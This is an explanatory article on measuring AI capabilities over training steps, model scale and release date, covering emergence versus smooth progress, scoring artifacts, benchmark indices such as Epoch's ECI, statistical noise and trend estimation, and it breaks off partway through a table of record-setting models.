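# Tracking emergence over time and detecting phase transitions in AI system measurements

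## What is tracked, and what counts as a transition

In AI evaluation, a measurement series is a set of repeated measurements of one capability or behaviour, ordered by a quantity such as training time, model size or release date. Evaluators build these series to find out whether the capability or behaviour is changing steadily, speeding up or changing all at once. Writers on AI mostly describe abrupt changes with two borrowed terms, "emergence" and "phase transition", and they use each for quite different patterns.

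### Three kinds of series

The most fine-grained time axis for a series of measurements is training itself. Training adjusts a network's parameters, its internal numbers, over many thousands of steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. An evaluator can give every checkpoint the same test. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides about 7,000 public checkpoints from 45 new training runs of small language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, nine runs differ only in the seed, the random value that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. A researcher can compare these runs to check whether a change at a given step recurs or happened by chance in one of them.

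Another kind of series compares finished models of increasing size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Compute and parameter count usually give curves of similar shape because developers tend to raise them together, but one can change without the other. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of the parameters of the related model Gopher but used about as much compute.

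The third clock is the calendar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and plots models by release date. It focuses on the frontier series, which keeps only models that beat every earlier model. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Since May 2026 METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are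 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A measurement can be tracked over training time, model size or release date, and these differ in how much else changes along with them. A later checkpoint from the same run is the same network trained for longer. Models of different sizes in one family usually share most of their training recipe. Models released at different times may differ in data, training method and developer, so a change in trend over calendar time can have many causes.

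### Level, velocity and acceleration

The level is the value at one point on the clock. Velocity is the change in level per unit of the clock, and acceleration is a rise in velocity. On the ECI, OpenAI's o1-mini stood at 136.6 on 12 September 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a rise of 25.8 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fits a line through all thirteen frontier models in that period and gets 14 points a year. For the frontier of non-reasoning models, its line rises by 6 points a year.

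The slope ratio is the later velocity divided by the earlier one, here 14 / 6, or about 2.3. The labels "earlier" and "later" are slightly loose because the two groups overlap in time. The last frontier model of the slower group came out in February 2025, five months after o1-mini.

### Smooth curves, kinks and jumps

A break is a point at which the rule that generates the series changes. Three of the patterns that people call emergence are easiest to tell apart in invented scores out of 100:

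| Clock | Smooth curve with a steep stretch | Kink | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 35 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 65 | 22 | 38 |
| 6 | 86 | 28 | 40 |
| 7 | 95 | 34 | 42 |
| 8 | 99 | 40 | 44 |

The smooth column has no break. A single formula, 100 / (1 + e^(−1.2(t − 4.5))), where t is the clock, produces all eight numbers. The gains from row to row are 4, 9, 21, 30, 21, 9 and 4, so the velocity rises and falls even though the formula stays the same. An evaluator who tested only at t = 2 and t = 7 would have seen values of 5 and 95, and might well have reported a leap.

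In the kink column, the velocity is 2 up to clock 4 and 6 afterwards, so the slope ratio is 3. The two lines meet at 16. In the jump column, the velocity is 2 before and after the jump, and the step from 16 to 38 is the usual 2 points plus a shift of 20.

Real series can combine a kink and a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both for reasoning models on three of its four measures: a one-off jump, and then a trend two to three times as fast. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led at 130.0 in June 2024. At 6 points a year, the frontier should have reached 131.4 when o1-mini appeared, but o1-mini scored 136.6, about 5 points higher. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.6 points. A separate Epoch AI analysis also found that the index steepened in 2024, but described it with a change in slope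 alone, a 90% acceleration in April, before any reasoning model was out.

### Phase transitions in the physicist's sense

Physicists use "phase transition" more narrowly than any of these. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) describes each transition using an order parameter, a quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases. The order parameter is density for water and steam, and magnetisation for a magnet. When an experimenter varies a control parameter such as temperature, the order parameter changes non-smoothly at a critical value. In a first-order transition it jumps, as density does when water boils.

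In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the order parameter leaves zero without jumping. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the order parameter is zero while a coefficient r is positive and has size √(−r/u) once r is negative, where u is a positive constant. With u = 1, its size is 0.1 at r = −0.01 and 0.2 at r = −0.04. The order parameter starts from zero and climbs very steeply, so a true phase transition can look more like a kink than a jump.

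Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. A phase transition is a point where the free energy is not smooth. The free energy is computed from a sum with one smooth, positive term for each arrangement of the system's parts, and a finite sum of such terms is smooth and positive, so the free energy is smooth too. Physicists took a while to accept this. According to Kadanoff, the audience at a 1937 meeting could not agree on whether such a sum could produce a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

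A finite system can, however, grow sharper as it gets larger, and this is what an experimenter can look for. Here are invented values of an order parameter for three sizes of one system:

| Control parameter | 100 parts | 900 parts | 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
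| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes up 0.44 of the control scale in the smallest system, 0.15 in the middle one and 0.04 in the largest, and all three curves cross at 0.50. In the limit of infinite size, the curve becomes a step. If the width had stayed at 0.15 regardless of the number of parts, a physicist would call the change a crossover, which is fast but stays smooth. The 900-part column alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

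The test therefore requires varying two things: a parameter that crosses its critical value, and the size of the system. Most AI series vary only one. In the charts by Wei and colleagues, model size is already the parameter being varied, so it can't also serve as the system size. A single training run can be tracked only by step, and a list of releases only by date. As a result, AI studies usually show a score used as a proxy for an order parameter, a steep stretch, and a rough threshold, but seldom show that the change sharpens as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the common practice of fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run far from sufficient for declaring a transition.

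A few studies go further, all with small networks. Lavie and colleagues analysed networks with a single layer of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words. They trained the networks to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. Their order parameter measures how strongly the attention follows the copying pattern, and their control parameter is the number of training sequences. With the usual form of attention, copying appeared abruptly at about 300 sequences, where their theory predicts a first-order transition that becomes exact in the limit of a large system. A simplified linear form of attention went through a continuous transition to a cruder pattern and then reached copying by a crossover.

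Bi and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face) and enlarged the task by raising that number, without changing the network. For addition, they did 6,500 runs, covering every combination of thirteen task sizes, ten amounts of training data and fifty seeds. The curves sharpened as the task grew and crossed where the network had seen about 39% of all possible sums. The variation between seeds also kept growing with task size. The researchers could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

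Researchers disagree about what "size" means. Bi and colleagues reject width and parameter count because changing them changes the kind of system under study, and *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the size of the task. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares eight model scales instead. To interpret a claim that a capability "sharpens with scale", an evaluator needs to know which kind of scale is meant.

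### How the words spread

The idea of emergence is usually traced to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Wei and colleagues used a later adaptation of the essay's idea, defining emergence as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". The immediate reason for applying the idea to language models was BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that scores on most of the tasks rose smoothly with model size, while on others they stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

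Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that extending the smaller models' curve could not have predicted it. They also called the pattern a phase transition. One of their cases is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM beat chance only at 540 billion. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion, so the ability could have appeared anywhere in that ninefold range, gradually or at once. Wei and colleagues did not treat such thresholds as fixed, since better data might lower them. Other researchers soon objected that some of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

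According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), this was the first definition made for language models and remains the most used. Researchers later applied the vocabulary of phase transitions to other variables. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes replacing temperature with training time, learning rate or model scale, and magnetisation with accuracy. *Emergence* (2025), an overview of the subject across the sciences, extends the term to calendar time, stating that the whole field seemed to pass through a "phase transition" when ChatGPT came out and that Wei and colleagues had made that idea rigorous. This gives Wei and colleagues too much credit, because their definition requires neither an order parameter nor any sharpening, and a smooth curve sampled at a few sizes can meet it.

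Some researchers openly use the looser sense. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) define a phase transition as any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. In one experiment, they varied an integer in the prompt and asked models whether it was larger than 42. A Mistral model trained to follow instructions changed its answers sharply at 42. This is a phase transition by their definition, though it amounts to knowing the order of the integers. When the prompt was just a number, every Pythia model they tried showed a similar shift between the numbers 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokenizer starts splitting numbers into two tokens at that point.

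*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, likewise uses the term for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal structure "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously". This distinction is justified because a capability can appear suddenly while the machinery behind it forms slowly, as happens in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In some controlled experiments, many components each changed gradually and only their sum changed abruptly. Different components can also take over a computation while the behaviour stays the same. A break in a series of test scores therefore shows when the model's behaviour changed, but the change inside the model may be earlier, slower or spread over many parts.

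### Why evaluators care

Much of safety testing uses existing models to draw conclusions about models that do not exist yet. Developers test checkpoints before training ends, and they test small models before they pay for a large one. Barez and colleagues point out that if a small increase in scale or training time can bring a new capability, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model, and trends fitted to small models are of little use for predicting larger ones.

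In the invented scores in the first table, the kink and jump series are identical up to clock 4, at 10, 12, 14 and 16. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once the score reaches 30. A straight line through these four scores reaches 30 at clock 11. In the kink series, the score passes 30 between clocks 6 and 7, after two readings, 22 and 28, that are already above the line. In the jump series, the score is 38 at clock 5, with no sign of the jump in the earlier readings.

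Whether a jump gives warning may depend on the kind of transition behind it. In the analysis by Lavie and colleagues, fluctuations grow before a continuous transition, so a monitor could in principle detect it in advance, but a first-order transition need not give this signal. They derived this for one layer of attention and a copying task, and nobody knows yet which kind of transition, if either, the capabilities of large models follow.

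## Choosing the measurement and the clock

An evaluator who builds a measurement series has to decide how to score the answers and what to put on the horizontal axis. Either decision can make steady progress look like a jump or hide a real jump.

### How scoring can create a jump

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a task calls for a 20-token answer, and the evaluator uses exact match, which gives a point only when all 20 tokens are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

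| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Exact match rises by 0.81 from top to bottom, and more than half of that rise comes from the last improvement in per-token accuracy, from 0.95 to 0.99.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this effect to explain the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues had catalogued a year earlier. They assume that a model's loss, its prediction error per token, falls smoothly with its parameter count N, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−loss), because the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The exact-match score is this probability raised to the power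 of the answer's length in tokens. The score changes smoothly with N, but on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis it stays near zero and then climbs. A longer answer moves the climb towards larger models without changing its shape on that axis. The formula treats errors on neighbouring tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true, but its curves look much like the published ones.

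Multiple-choice tests have a threshold of their own, because a model scores a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With one correct option and three equally probable wrong ones, raising the correct option's probability from 24% to 26% changes the score from zero to a full point.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the ability appeared suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or the multiple-choice rule. The jumps of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice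 tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. The researchers also produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks just by picking a suitable score.

Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has a true exact-match rate of 1.2%, and it has a 31% chance of getting none of 100 questions right. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

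Their count of how many BIG-bench scores ever show emergence is a weaker part of their case, because the formula behind it can miss a large jump. It divides each series' total range by a typical step between neighbouring models (the root of the median squared step). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the counterexample of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence even though the final step is 70 points. The 92% figure came from hand-labelled cases and does not depend on this formula.

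### What survives a continuous score

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks exact match is the score people care about. For 15 + 23, for example, the only useful answer is 38. Partial credit can also be arbitrary. If the right answer is 378 and each digit is a token, edit distance treats 379 and 978 as equally wrong. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can finish a 20-step procedure has good reason to score completion.

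This reply defends the importance of the jumps, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the models. Wei accepted that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable, because Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

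Other replies dispute that progress is smooth. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three BIG-bench tasks with measures that give partial credit for overlapping text, and scores on all three still jumped. This is fairly weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues list one of those measures, a version of ROUGE, among the scores that can distort progress. A better example is transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where Wei points to a large kink in the loss itself.

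*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested training checkpoints on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same point. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models using a variant of the Brier score. By this measure, performance improved smoothly on a set of Persian questions where accuracy had jumped, but it still rose sharply on MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions.

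Wu and Lo also found a reason for the flat stretch before the rise. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, the smaller models' results on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave 18% on average to the correct option and 29% to the one that would be right without the "doesn't". The sharp rise began roughly where results on the easy questions, after a dip, started to improve again. Using only models from before the rise, Wu and Lo fitted easy and hard questions separately and predicted the rise better than a single S-curve did. This partly answers Wei's challenge, though they made the prediction in hindsight, after locating the threshold by eye.

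Sharp changes also occur within single training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They used one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same skill jump at slightly different steps, and averaging would blur the jumps. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Although probability is continuous, it can exaggerate a change. If the log-probability rises from −5 to −1 in steps of one, the probability goes from 0.007 to 0.02, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37. Evaluators should therefore plot the log-probability too. According to Barez and colleagues, other studies have found sharp transitions in the loss on single examples.

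Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) draw on both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They saw the same split in MMLU loss after partly resetting and retraining a small Qwen model 80 times.

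Suppose, hypothetically, that successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 5, and that 10%, 40% and 80% of runs succeed at three model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 13.5 to 39 to 73, but an evaluator with one run per size might record 5, 5 and 90. The last model can do something the other two cannot, but the size at which the jump appears is partly luck. The addition experiment also had a real threshold. No network below a minimum size succeeded, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at that minimum, well below the size at which most seeds succeeded.

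A jump in exact match alone is poor evidence of a break, but the evidence is much stronger if the jump also appears in the loss and in several seeds.

### Floors and ceilings

Every test with a fixed set of questions has a lowest and a highest useful score. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, and wrong answer keys can make 100% impossible. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes how the ECI corrects for both by setting the guessing score to 0 and the highest possible score to 1. A raw 40% on a four-option test becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers. The highest possible score on those tiers was therefore 57%, so a raw 45% becomes 45 / 57, or 79%.

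Rescaling does not restore information lost near the ends of the score range. Once models approach the ceiling, the series flattens even if they are improving as fast as before. On a standard S-shaped curve, going from 95% to 98% takes about the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 72%. Near the floor, a series can stay flat for years and then seem to rise suddenly when models become able to solve the easiest questions. Both effects look like changes in the rate of improvement. The simplest protection is a test with a wide range of difficulty. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%.

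### Linear and logarithmic clocks

Suppose a score rises by one point for every billion parameters, so models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 1, 10 and 100. If parameter count is plotted on a linear axis, the points lie on a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase has the same width, but the score rises by 9 over the first and by 90 over the second, so growth seems to accelerate sharply.

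A logarithmic axis can also make a change look slower. In a training run of 100,000 steps, a change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 takes up 1% of a linear axis but 6% of a logarithmic one that starts at step 1. A change between steps 50,000 and 100,000 takes up half of the linear axis and the same 6% of the logarithmic one.

Changing the clock preserves a true jump or a kink. It also preserves the ratio of the slopes measured right at the kink, because it multiplies the slopes on both sides by the same factor. But away from the kink, a straight line on one clock becomes a curve on the other, so an evaluator who fits two straight lines on the wrong clock can find a kink in a smooth series.

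Some critics attribute emergent abilities to plotting on a logarithmic axis. Wei redrew one of the 2022 charts on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports an abrupt change on a linear scale of training steps, in a model with 3.6 million parameters. The change appeared in measures of the words the model produced, such as their average length and how many were spelled correctly, but not in the loss curves.

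A logarithmic clock usually suits model size, because developers increase size by multiplication. Each PaLM model, for example, was about eight times as large as the one before. For training runs, the choice of clock also affects which checkpoints to save. The Pythia developers saved checkpoints at doubling steps up to 512 and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Because the later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 900 steps can look as sudden as one that takes 50.

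Loss can serve as a clock. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* orders checkpoints by their loss in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and finds that performance starts to rise quickly once loss falls below a certain value. This is useful for comparing models with different amounts of training, but loss usually falls more and more slowly as scale increases. If it falls as the parameter count to the power −0.1, cutting it by a tenth takes nearly three times as many parameters. A rise in performance over a small range of loss may therefore cover a wide range of model sizes.

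### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely stays between its floor and its ceiling for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, which became the basis of the ECI. Their model is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

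Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose two benchmarks both have slope 1, and the easier one has difficulty 0. An old model scores 73% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 1. A middle model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 2, and it scores 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A new model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 50% has a capability of 3, two units above the old model. Ho and colleagues did this for all their data at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They chose the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that made the squared prediction errors small.

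The data do not determine this scale's zero point or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are halved and all slopes are doubled. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were at 1.81 and 2.65 in the 2025 paper, so one of the old units equals about 24 ECI points. A velocity can be interpreted only with its unit, but a slope ratio is the same on both scales because the unit cancels.

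The ECI fit has also changed. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that gives each capability a range of plausible values. The two anchor models have no range because their values are fixed by definition, so the ranges for other models describe their positions relative to the anchors. New data can shift the values of old models, so an evaluator should not join readings from different versions of the index.

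The same progress can look sudden on one benchmark and gradual on another because their slopes differ. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, and at that rate the gain would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

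### What a single number leaves out

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large common factor and a much smaller, borderline second one. The second factor combines skill at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, with weakness at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors, with Claude models doing better than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

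A sudden gain in one skill may barely move the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so someone looking for breaks could miss it. A very specialised model can also get a low ECI while leading its own field. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity as well. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities for each model instead of one.

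Critics also doubt that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the spacing comes from the sigmoid, which Epoch AI assumes has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. According to the essay, this would not change the broad picture much. A larger problem, it argues, is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in benchmark design could look like a change in AI progress.

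The choice of vertical axis matters as much as the choice of clock. When the ECI was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a sevenfold yearly increase in the time horizon. The same progress therefore looks like a straight line on a chart of ECI scores and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. An evaluator who wants to claim an acceleration should look for it on an axis where the earlier trend was straight.

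*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that a total score can't distinguish broad progress from a single new skill. If a model gains 20 percentage points on a set of 300 mathematics problems, it has solved 60 more. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems, and someone has to read the problems to find out which. The essay also argues that combining benchmarks may not fix this, since 20 benchmarks with shared biases might carry only as much information as three independent ones.

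### How much noise a score carries

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those it could have included, so a model's score has sampling error. If the model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error, the typical size of that sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions and 50% accuracy, it is 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two such independent measurements has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5.0 points, and a 95% margin of error of ±9.8 points.

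| Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% margin on a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 13.9 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 4,800 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. With 200 questions, a rise from 50% to 58% between two models is within the margin. The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and a model always gets all five questions in a group right or all five wrong, the test effectively has 40 questions and the standard error is 7.9 points.

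Running the same questions several times reduces only part of this noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Of the total variance of 0.25 per question, 0.16 comes from differences between questions and 0.09 from luck on each attempt. Averaging five runs divides only the 0.09 by five, so the standard error on 200 questions falls from 3.5 to 3.0 points. No number of runs would bring it below 2.8. If the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on these 200 questions, differences between them add no error, and five runs reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to about 0.9.

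Pairing, in which the evaluator gives both models the same questions and compares them question by question, often gains more precision. Suppose the older model gets 100 of 200 questions right and the newer one gets 112, a gain of 6 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the gain is 9.8 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Suppose also that the newer model solved 18 questions that the older one missed, missed 6 that the older one solved, and got the same result on the other 176. With pairing, the standard error of the gain is √(18 + 6 − 12²/200) / 200, or 2.4 points, which gives a margin of 4.7 points, smaller than the gain. Pairing helps when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, which is common for neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

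None of these margins accounts for random variation between training runs. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, networks that differed only in their seed could succeed or fail outright. Someone who had trained only one of them could not have discovered this by adding more questions.

### Choices to fix before looking at the data

With three scores and two clocks, an evaluator can draw six charts of the same results. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a false break, the chance of at least one would be 26%. The charts share their data, so the real figure would be lower, but anyone who picks the most striking chart afterwards will still find too many breaks. It helps to write down the following before seeing any results:

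- The score on which the decision will rest, and a continuous score, preferably the log-probability of the correct answer, to plot beside it.
- The exact questions, the guessing floor, the highest possible score, and any groups by difficulty or topic that will get their own charts.
- The prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed. The ECI takes a model's best result across settings, a rule that can favour models tested in more of them.
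- The clock, whether it is linear or logarithmic, and the points at which to measure.
- The smallest change that would matter, and enough questions to detect it. For a 5-point change between two independent scores near 50%, a 95% margin of that size takes about 770 questions.
- The number of repeated runs and, where the evaluator controls training, of seeds.
- The models that will enter the series, and the version of any combined index.

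The evaluator should also specify in the plan what would count against a break. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed emergence survives a different score, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. If the evaluator names the alternative scores, subsets and prompts in advance, it is hard to later present a jump that appears in only one of them as a general change.

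## Estimating velocity and trend

An evaluator never sees a model's true level and has to estimate velocity from readings that contain some error. An estimate from only the last few readings is current but erratic, and including more readings makes it steadier but turns it into an average over the past.

### From two readings to a fitted line

The simplest estimator subtracts one reading from the next and divides by the time between them, Δt. If each reading has an independent error with variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ². Dividing by Δt divides the variance by Δt², so the estimated velocity has variance 2σ²/Δt² and a standard error of 1.41σ/Δt. An evaluator who tests checkpoints ten times as often therefore gets velocity estimates with a standard error ten times as large. Testing neighbouring checkpoints on the same questions reduces this error if it makes their errors positively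 correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/Δt², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the standard error by more than half.

A least-squares line uses every reading in a window. Its slope is Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the time of a reading, y is its value, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages over the window. The variance of the slope is σ²/Σ(t − t̄)², which becomes 12σ²/(n(n² − 1)Δt²) for n equally spaced readings. For n = 2 this is 2σ²/Δt², as before.

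| Readings in the window | Standard error of the slope, in units of σ/Δt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 0.07 |

Most of the gain comes from the longer span. Doubling the span with the same number of readings divides the variance of the slope by four, while doubling the number of readings within a long window only about halves it. However, a longer window takes longer to reflect a change in velocity. If the velocity rose from 6 to 14 in the middle of the window, the fitted slope is 10, which matches neither the old velocity nor the new one.

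### Thirteen record-setting models

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 list thirteen reasoning models that each set a record on the ECI when they came out. The last two columns below give the velocity since the previous record and its standard error, both in points a year. The standard errors use σ = 1.16, the typical scatter of the thirteen models around their fitted line.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Days since last record | Velocity | Standard error |
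|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | | | |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 96 | 22.9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 104 | 6.9 | 6 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 16 | 55.5 | 37 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 55 | 3.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 58 | 15.7 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 42 | 24.1 | 14 |
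| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 23 | 31.9 | 26 |
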